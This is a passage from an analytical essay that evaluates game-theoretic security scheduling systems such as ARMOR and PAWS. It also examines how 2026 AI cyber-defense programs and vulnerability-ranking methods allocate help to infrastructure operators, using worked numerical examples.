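Maya's estimate of the net benefit depends almost entirely on the assumption that two teams with ARMOR do the work of four without it. The simulation in which three dog teams outperformed six makes that plausible if the model's assumptions hold. However, Jain and colleagues wrote in 2010 that ARMOR made it easier for the police to schedule additional units, which is hard to reconcile with halving the number of teams. In the sensitivity analysis, Maya varies the overtime share, the years of use and the value of seizures, but not the number of teams. If ARMOR had replaced one team instead of two, the net benefit would have been about $15.6 million. The wages were also those of the airport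 police, so "the US government" is a loose description of who saved the money.

The $35.5 million figure for PROTECT is the estimated value of making ports harder to attack at the same cost, not money the Coast Guard saved. It covers six years of past use and four years of expected future use. Tambe dates the program from 2011 to 2017, so the expected future use may never have happened. If the benefits were spread evenly over the ten years, excluding those four would lower the estimate by about $14 million.

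For IRIS, the center had to value better protection of flights without knowing how likely an attack was. Farrow and von Winterfeldt report that this is possible "given the rationality assumption". Their reasoning is roughly that if a government sensibly spends $100 million on a service, the service must be worth at least that much, so a tool that makes it 10% more effective is worth something like $10 million, whatever the absolute risk. They acknowledge large uncertainties about the reduction in risk and try wide ranges of inputs to account for them.

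Critics of the air marshals reject this assumption. Writers for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argue that marshals fly on little more than 5% of flights and would not be worth their cost even at 20%. If they are right, the service's budget is a poor measure of its value, and most of the $594 million estimate is unsupported. But if the service is worth its cost, a better schedule could easily be worth more than the $1.75 million spent on IRIS.

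The center that estimated the value of these systems also helped fund ARMOR and counts it among its own products. Its studies were peer reviewed and include enough detail for others to find their weak points, as the ARMOR calculation shows. For the Coast Guard study, staff chose from 200 products by rating their likely use and impact, and Maya states that the selection isn't representative. von Winterfeldt and colleagues describe the method as good for order-of-magnitude estimates. As such estimates, the studies support the claim that the software cost little compared with the operations it scheduled, but not any particular figure for dollars saved.

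### Which systems are still running

It is uncertain whether any of the six models is in use in 2026. Kim and colleagues list the airport police, the air marshals and the Coast Guard among past deployments but name no current user.

| System | Latest evidence of use |
|---|---|
| ARMOR | Ten years of use to 2017, the last four through a company called AVATA |
| IRIS | In use from 2009, with no end date given |
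| GUARDS | Tests only |
| PROTECT | 2011 to 2017 |
| TRUSTS | Still under evaluation in An and Tambe's 2017 overview |
| PAWS | Available through SMART, a platform for about 800 parks, in 2022 |

According to a CREATE fact sheet (2025), the airport police, the air marshals and the Coast Guard all use versions of ARMOR. But its file name is dated July 2019, and by Tambe's dates PROTECT had already ended by then, so the present-tense wording may be out of date.

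PAWS has the best prospects because it became part of software that parks already used. Tambe names seven parks on the platform, from Cambodia to Zimbabwe. The others depended more on a university team, and one lesson on Tambe's slides is that the developers should have set an end date for their involvement. ARMOR's move to a company cost $250,000 for an upgrade and $150,000 for three years of fees, which is a small sum for a large airport but might not be for a small water utility.

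### Objections and replies

The payoffs are officials' guesses, which nobody can check against attacks that haven't happened. Pita and colleagues agree that turning experts' knowledge into numbers takes a lot of work and that the process needs improvement. Part of their answer is that the games allow for several attacker types and users can change the inputs. A better defense may be that rough guesses are still useful. In the four-site example, suppose B is really worth 100 but the office thinks it is worth 80. The levelled plan based on the wrong value has a worst expected loss of 58.8, compared with 50 for the best plan based on the right value and 75 for equal shares. The office therefore keeps about two-thirds of the benefit of levelling despite the mistake. Guesses are more dangerous in plans that steer an attacker between nearly equal targets.

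Keeping the airport's payoffs secret is sensible, because publishing them would show attackers what the police most want to protect. But secrecy also hides errors and favoritism. An agency could let a cleared outside reviewer check the payoffs without publishing them. GAO's review of the advice to the air marshals shows that this kind of oversight is possible.

Another objection is that the models leave things out. The developers changed the model to account for interrupted inspectors, but other omissions are harder to fix. ARMOR covers one airport, so it doesn't account for an attack that moves to a different one. IRIS takes the number of marshals as given, so it can't be used to judge whether the money would do more elsewhere. *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) compares marshals with secondary cockpit barriers and a program that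 arms pilots, and accounts for the other layers of security an attacker would have to get past. That comparison has to come before the scheduling. The models also ignore the burden of switching between defenses. Špačková and Špaček raise this problem but think the burden may be negligible for a patrol that goes to one terminal instead of another, though it wouldn't be for engineers who have to learn a new plant each time.

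There are also few independent evaluations. The developers or their university ran most of the studies described here, and the air marshals kept theirs secret. Špačková and Špaček are outsiders, but they only reviewed published work. They concluded that the models are useful, but warned that nobody can measure deterrence directly, that too many things affect arrest records for a comparison to mean much, and that laboratory experiments mostly use students. The last point applies less to security games, where the players included online workers and former intelligence officers, though neither group is a sample of terrorists.

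Jain and colleagues regard continued use by the police and the marshals as perhaps the most conclusive evidence for the systems. Adoption shows that experienced users found the schedules practical and no worse than their own, but an agency might also keep a program because it saves hours of tedious planning. Tambe partly attributes the limited evidence to AI conferences, which at the time showed little interest in work without a new method, so researchers got little credit for careful evaluation.

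A lack of trust also limited where the models were used. After the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, Tambe's group developed a method for placing police checkpoints on city roads. It could choose locations for 15 checkpoints in a network of 20,000 roads in under 20 minutes, and in 2016 the group presented it at India's national police academy. The lesson, according to Tambe's slides, is that the group could not build trust without spending time working alongside the police. In Los Angeles the group had spent that time, and the police used its model for years.

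### Software and networks

Jain and colleagues suggested in 2010 that the same approach would suit computer networks, because defenders there also can't cover everything and attackers also watch them. Tambe's 2022 slides list cybersecurity and software testing among new applications. Kim and colleagues also mention cybersecurity, but the deployments they name are all physical. They propose research on using security games to decide which training data for AI models to audit, where to send scarce reviewers and which model to trust with which task, and they expect the payoffs to be hard to estimate there as well.

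The deployed systems all scheduled people who could move between locations, so their closest match in infrastructure is a monitoring team that rotates among utilities. Results from airports and ports give some reason to think that such a team would use its time better by choosing sites with calculated probabilities than by following habit or dividing its visits evenly. They offer much less guidance on which utilities should get lasting repairs.

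The evaluation methods may transfer better than the software. Intruders probe internet-connected controllers far more often than terrorists attack airports, so a state office could copy the park trials. It could predict how likely intruders are to try each utility, place the same sensors at some utilities with high predicted likelihood and some with low, and count attempts at each over six months. Counting for longer would also show whether protecting some utilities shifted attempts to others, which the park trials did not measure.

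## How the AI defense programs of 2026 choose whom to help

In 2026, AI companies and the US government set up several programs that give infrastructure operators AI tools, and sometimes engineers, to find and repair flaws. Under the published rules, a company invites partners, operators apply, or a security firm passes the tools on to its own customers. The announcements mention no game-theoretic method for choosing recipients, though organizers may rank applicants in ways they haven't published.

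| Program | What it offers | Who can take part | How recipients get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Restricted flaw-finding models | About 50 organizations from April, about 200 from June | Anthropic selects them, and they must meet security requirements |
| Credits for state and local governments (Anthropic) | Up to $15 million in model use, plus training | State, local, tribal and territorial governments | Application |
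| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program (Anthropic) | Models, on-site engineers, threat research | 11 security and engineering firms, for use with their customers | Being a customer of one of the firms |
| Daybreak for America (OpenAI) | Model access and training | Local governments, water and electricity suppliers, regional banks and others | No published order of priority |
| Scan for Good (Wiz) | Free scans of internet-facing systems | Any infrastructure operator | Application, and permission to scan |
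| Project Watershed 250 (White House and Texas) | Free testing and help with repairs | Texas water and wastewater utilities | Volunteering |
| Gold Eagle (US government) | A shared ranking of flaws and coordination of fixes | Software organizations and infrastructure operators | Gold Eagle ranks flaws, not sites |

### The companies' programs

Glasswing's first partners included Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits. The roughly 150 organizations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries and included operators and suppliers in power, water, health care and communications. Digital Watch's *Anthropic expands AI cybersecurity programme for critical infrastructure* reports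 that participants had by then found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. That figure doesn't measure how many they repaired.

The US government also influenced who got the strongest models. After a government-led review that began on June 12, Anthropic confirmed that it would restore access to a newer model, Mythos 5, for selected US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Cyber Security News' *Anthropic Confirms Claude Mythos 5 Redeployment for US Critical Infrastructure Organizations*.

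The credits for state and local governments pay for models that anyone can use, such as Claude Opus 4.8. Smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each, and Anthropic said it might add places for large local bodies, including the special districts that run power, water, transit and ports. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that participants work in groups with weekly training from Anthropic's staff, and that California and Texas were among the first to join. Anthropic said one state's security team had found more than 40 flaws within hours. At $100,000 each, the whole $15 million would cover 150 governments. Texas alone has more than 7,400 public water systems, though not all are government-owned.

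The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, part of the October Cyber Mission, works through intermediaries. Its partners include the consultancies Accenture and Deloitte, the security firms CrowdStrike and Dragos, and the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. Johnson reports that Anthropic wants to start with "a small cohort of providers" to learn which methods work. The company has separately offered models and technical support to more than half the US states. According to Sabin, several partners were already using Claude to repair flaws when the program began, but Anthropic has not said how many plants have been repaired.

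OpenAI has committed much more money. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks*, its $1 billion initiative, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, consists of subsidized model access, training, technical support and partnerships around the world. The US program, Daybreak for America, includes a pilot that trains state and local defenders through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which has lost federal funding. OpenAI is also working with more than 35 technology and security services to build its models into their products.

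Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, invited every infrastructure operator to apply for free scans in September. Geller (2026), in *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities*, reports that Wiz will examine public websites and applications "where authorized", and that its targets range from the operational technology of poorly funded utilities to widely used software packages. Such a scan covers roughly what an outside attacker can see. It can detect a controller left exposed to the internet but reveals little of the network behind it.

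### Texas and the federal clearinghouse

Project Watershed 250 began on August 31 in San Antonio. Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead "Project Watershed 250" cybersecurity pilot* promises participating utilities thorough security assessments and hands-on help with repairs. It gives an email address for interested parties but does not name any participating utilities. A dozen companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Dragos and Palo Alto Networks, appeared at the launch.

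The pilot almost certainly lasts six months, so it should run until about the end of February 2027, and it has no final results yet. At the launch, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, called it a "six-month pilot program," as quoted in Starks (2026), *'Watershed 250' test program in Texas looks to private sector*. Route Fifty's *White House launches water cybersecurity pilot in Texas* (2026) and Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) also give six months, but Cybersecurity Dive reported 60 days.

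The White House picked Texas partly because the state was ready, having created Texas Cyber Command the year before with $135 million. Officials had planned the pilot before suspected Iranian hackers attacked water systems in Minnesota and other states over the summer. Governor Greg Abbott said the attacks hit 30 systems in 12 states, more than earlier press counts. Cairncross defended starting with one state by saying that people roll their eyes at 50-state solutions. He also rejected simply giving utilities money. The administration plans to extend the approach to other states and sectors.

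Under the Biden administration, the Environmental Protection Agency required audits of water systems' cybersecurity, but it withdrew the rule after some Republican-led states challenged it in court. Unlike the Texas approach, a requirement reaches utilities that would never volunteer, though it doesn't give them anyone to do the work.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of June 2, gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form the federal clearinghouse, a body that "coordinates and deconflicts scanning for software vulnerabilities", checks the findings and sets priorities for fixes. The order directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help state and local authorities and infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools. It also directed budget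 officials to look for federal grant money for applicants who develop AI that detects flaws. It did not direct them to look for grants for installing fixes, although installation is the slower step. It did expand a federal hiring program for cybersecurity specialists.

The clearinghouse opened in mid-July as Gold Eagle. It brings together the White House, CISA, the Treasury and the Defense Department with software organizations and infrastructure operators. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), it mainly coordinates and can't order companies to fix anything, and at launch the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown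 but thought the program could help organizations decide what to patch first.

The White House left CISA, the agency that knows infrastructure operators best, off its AI task force. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that without CISA the group could struggle to work with operators.

### When the important sites don't apply

A program that takes applications gives help to whoever asks for it. Under the allocation models, a defender would start from the harm an attack could do and consider what the attacker would do next. How much the two approaches differ depends on who applies.

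Suppose the state office divides its one unit of protection as well as it can, but only among the sites that apply. The table shows the expected loss if the attacker can strike one site and if it can strike all four.

| Sites that apply | One strike | Four strikes |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 47.1 | 150 |
| A and B | 50 | 150 |
| A only | 80 | 150 |
| B, C and D | 100 | 170 |

The office loses very little if C and D don't apply. If A doesn't apply, an attacker who hits only one target will hit A, and the loss is the same as if the office had helped no one. Against an attacker who hits everything, A's absence raises the loss only from 150 to 170, because protecting B prevents a loss of 80 whether or not A is protected. An open call for applications is therefore much less harmful if most attacks are indiscriminate. The summer's attacks on water systems may have been indiscriminate, but the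 evidence isn't enough to tell.

Organizers could fix most of this by identifying the few sites that matter most, calling to recruit them, and leaving the remaining places open to applicants. Anthropic may add places for large power and water districts, which would be a small step in this direction.

Important sites may not apply because they are poorly defended. Applying takes staff time, and meeting Glasswing's security requirements takes much more. Anthropic has a reason for those requirements, since stolen access could do great harm, but they direct help to sites that are already well defended. If A already had coverage of 0.5 and B had none, the expected losses would be 50 at A and 80 at B. Only A would meet the requirements, and protecting it further would leave the largest expected loss at 80.

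This criticism fits hospitals and utilities better than Glasswing's first partners. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a report from the think tank IAPS, described the first phase as limited to a few major technology companies. Thousands of other organizations run those companies' software, so when one of the companies fixes a flaw, it also protects its customers, including many that could never have qualified for the program.

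Selecting operators through a security firm's customer list has a different weakness. Large operators are more likely to hire such firms, and attacks on them usually do more damage, so the list may resemble a ranking by consequence. But the firm is paid to protect its clients, so it has no financial reason to care if a hacker gives up on one of them and attacks a small utility that has never hired a security firm. Anthropic or a government could correct this by asking each partner to take on some non-customers, chosen by consequence. We can't tell how much that would cost without knowing who pays for the models.

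Deflection is also a problem for the Texas pilot. Suppose it protects 100 of the state's 7,400 public water systems. An attacker who picks one at random would hit a protected system about 1.4% of the time, and one who can try a second system would hardly be slowed. Even if the pilot protected all of Texas, an intruder working from abroad could reach Oklahoma just as easily. This is a weak objection to a pilot, whose purpose, in Cairncross's words, is to "find out what works", but it is a reason to track attacks on unprotected systems too. If more utilities volunteer than the companies can handle, Texas Cyber Command could choose among them by lottery and count break-in attempts at the winners, at the losers and at nearby utilities that never applied. Comparing winners with losers would show whether the help works, and a rise in attempts at the utilities that never applied would suggest deflection.

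### Scanning the same site twice

A well-run Texas water district could apply to Anthropic for credits, to OpenAI for Daybreak, to Wiz for a scan and to Watershed 250 for an assessment. It might also be a client of Dragos or Palo Alto Networks, which take part in both the Texas pilot and Anthropic's infrastructure program. A district whose only operator also reads the meters might not have time to apply to any of them.

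Suppose four programs can each serve a quarter of all sites. If they coordinate, every site gets help from one of them. If each independently picks its quarter at random, 0.75⁴ or about 32% of sites get nothing, while about 26% get help from two or more programs. If all four take applications from the same well-staffed quarter, the other 75% get nothing.

A second scan of a site finds new flaws, but fewer than a first scan of another site would. If each scan independently finds 60% of a site's flaws, the first finds 60 in every 100 and the second finds another 24. At a site that had never been scanned, the second scan would have found 60. The gap is wider in practice because engineers can't keep up with the results of the first scan.

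Repeated scanning of shared code also wastes the time of people who are already overloaded. More than a fifth of the findings in Anthropic's public ledger are duplicates, and someone had to recognize each one. Of these programs' founding documents, only the executive order assigns anyone to prevent overlap. It gives the job to Gold Eagle, which can coordinate only the companies that choose to report where they are scanning. A simple shared register of which sites have had which scans would provide most of the benefit, but it would have to stay secret because it would be just as useful to an attacker.

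The programs also divide into those that repair shared code and those that help one site at a time. The first group includes the free scanner for open-source projects, Glasswing's work with large software makers and, to a lesser extent, the involvement of Hitachi and Rockwell. Rockwell makes industrial controllers, so a flaw it repairs in its own product can protect every plant that installs the update. The second group includes the credits, the Texas pilot and most of Daybreak. The earlier calculation supports starting with shared code, as long as the fix is cheap. CSIS makes a similar distinction without using a model. It wants general-purpose patches to be open source and expects other flaws to need a repair made for one system.

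No organizer has published how it balances the two. OpenAI's $1 billion is probably larger than everything else in the table combined. Axios' account of it mostly describes individual organizations, except for about 35 services that will build the models into their own tools.

### How operators rank flaws

Once a site has help, operators mostly use three kinds of information to decide which flaws to fix first. Each kind helps them answer a different question.

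A severity score estimates how bad a flaw is in itself. The usual one, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, runs from 0 to 10. The score is higher if an attacker can use the flaw over a network, without a password and without tricking a user, and if success gives full control of the machine. A flaw with all of these features scores close to 10. The same flaw gets the same basic score on a computer that runs a lobby display and on one that controls a chlorine pump. Users can adjust the score for their own site, but that again takes somebody who knows the site.

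Since 2021, CISA has published a list of security flaws that attackers have already exploited. The directive that created the list ordered federal civilian agencies to fix those flaws by set dates. The list comes too late to protect the first victims of each flaw.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System uses machine learning to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days, based on past attacks, published attack code and features of the flaw. A plant that stops for maintenance once a year goes through about twelve of these 30-day periods between opportunities to act.

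Rankings matter because most flaws are harmless in practice. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of them, and more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). That would make roughly 1,400 exploited flaws. An operator who fixed flaws in random order would fix about 71 for every one that attackers exploited. Severity scores are of limited help. Even if half of all flaws scored high or critical and every exploited flaw was in that half, the operator would still fix about 36 for each exploited one. A list of exploited flaws does far better because it is meant to include only flaws that attackers have used.

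But the 1.4% reflects what attackers did while defenders were fixing some flaws and ignoring others. Attackers who find their preferred flaws fixed will look at the other 98.6%, and the result will depend on how many do.

Suppose plant A has five open flaws and can fix two of them in this year's maintenance window. A successful attack causes a loss of 100. Each flaw gives an intruder a different chance of getting in, and intruders have already used two of the five elsewhere.

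| Flaw | Chance that an intruder who uses it gets in | On the list of exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | No |
| 2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.5 | No |
| 4 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.1 | No |

A copycat uses only attacks that already circulate, so it can exploit only flaws 2 and 4. An adaptive intruder examines the plant's software and exploits the best flaw still open.

| Flaws the plant fixes | Expected loss to a copycat | Expected loss to an adaptive intruder |
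|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 (the list) | 0 | 90 |
| 1 and 2 (the easiest to use) | 30 | 50 |
| 1, 2 and 4 (if there is time for three) | 0 | 50 |

If the plant has time for two fixes, it should follow the list when fewer than about 43% of its likely intruders are adaptive, and otherwise fix the two easiest flaws. With time for three, it can fix everything on the list and the easiest unlisted flaw, so the choice matters much less.

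For now, the list is probably the better guide for most utilities, because the autumn's AI-assisted attacks relied on familiar kinds of weakness. That could change quickly. Writing a new attack used to take enough work that an intruder whose usual method failed might give up. If AI makes it easy, more intruders will behave like the adaptive one, and a list of past attacks will protect against fewer of them.

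Published predictions can also show attackers which flaws to use. If every operator fixes only the flaws that score above a cutoff, an attacker can look up the ones just below it. The prediction model will learn from the new attacks and raise those flaws' scores, but by then the attacker can have moved on to others. Brown and Cox's ranked list of attacks failed for the same reason. The remedy is to rank flaws by how easily an attacker could use them, whether or not anyone has yet. AI tools can help by trying to build working attacks, although people still need to check the tools' severity ratings.

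Flaw rankings also leave out which sites have each flaw, and that information can reverse the order. Suppose one flaw exposes only site A, another exposes both B and C, and Gold Eagle can speed up one fix. Against a single strike, it should fix the flaw at A, which leaves a worst loss of 80 at B instead of 100 at A. Against criminals who hit every exposed site, it should fix the flaw at B and C, which prevents losses of 130 instead of 100. To take this into account, a clearinghouse would need to know which plants run which software, and many utilities couldn't supply a reliable inventory.

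Public bodies are rebuilding their flaw records. In September CISA ended its weekly roundups of new flaws as part of a shift toward setting priorities (Geller, 2026, *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*). In August the National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for advice on modernizing the national database of flaws, which it maintains. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing four structural changes, arguing that AI-driven threats are outpacing the old methods. CSIS wants CISA to design a system that tracks break-ins and uses them to set patching priorities, with a new research center taking over the routine data work. Recording break-ins faster would give attackers less time to use a flaw before it is listed.

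These methods rank flaws, so none of them would have done much to protect the controllers that intruders reached over the internet without exploiting any flaw. Those controllers needed to be disconnected from the internet.

### Access without staff

On August 27, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. They called for "collective action" to protect hospitals, water plants and other infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They asked for wider access to defensive AI models and threat intelligence, faster repair of high-risk flaws, and more government money, but promised no money of their own.

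*AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026), from the cybersecurity research and advisory firm IANS, quotes practitioners who objected that access was the wrong thing to offer. Summer Craze Fowler said that no amount of access would help an operator whose staff don't know what to do with it. Fowler added that AI models behave unpredictably and need firm controls, and asked, "who is building that at a local water company?" Wolfgang Goerlich counted 116 signatories to the letter and pointed out that "not one hospital or water utility signed". Josh More argued that dull measures, such as retiring old systems, dividing networks and limiting what each user can do, are more effective than learning another security product.

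State officials have made much the same complaint. Their technology and security chiefs need more money, staff and training to protect water, energy and health care, according to a report covered in *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat* (Jones, 2026). The summer's attacks support More in particular, because taking a controller off the internet doesn't require access to a model. It requires someone to drive to the pump station and find another way for the operator to reach the controller.

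The critics don't oppose the tools, though. Fowler asked for trained defenders, perhaps an "AI Defense Corps", along with subsidized tools and programs that help operators use them. The disagreement is mostly about whether tools help on their own, and some simple arithmetic helps separate the cases.

If a utility's engineer spends six hours a week sorting security reports and four making repairs, an AI tool that cuts the sorting to one hour leaves nine hours for repairs. The same tool adds nothing at a utility where nobody has time for security. Because AI tools make existing staff time more productive, giving every utility equal access widens the gap between those with engineers and those without. IANS recommends an AI tool for sorting flaws as a realistic first use of free access at thinly staffed organizations. That advice suits a utility with one overworked engineer, but it won't help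 utilities that have no engineer.

Several programs already combine access to AI models with practical support. Anthropic's credits come with weekly training, its October program sends engineers, OpenAI pays for training and technical support, and the Texas pilot offers hands-on repairs. These programs are better designed than ones that offer access alone, but training only helps a utility that has staff to train. Many operators also need more people who understand the physical systems, according to Axios' account of Daybreak, and a few weeks of lessons about a model won't teach that.

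The allocation models fit visiting engineers better than any other part of these programs, because there are few engineers and each new plant requires setup work. So an organizer should send them to a small number of high-consequence plants, keep them there until they finish, and use shared repairs for the thousands of small plants. Credits are easier to spread but matter less. Press accounts of Anthropic's October program don't give the number of engineers. A state office could judge how much protection is on offer better from that number than from the size of any credit budget.
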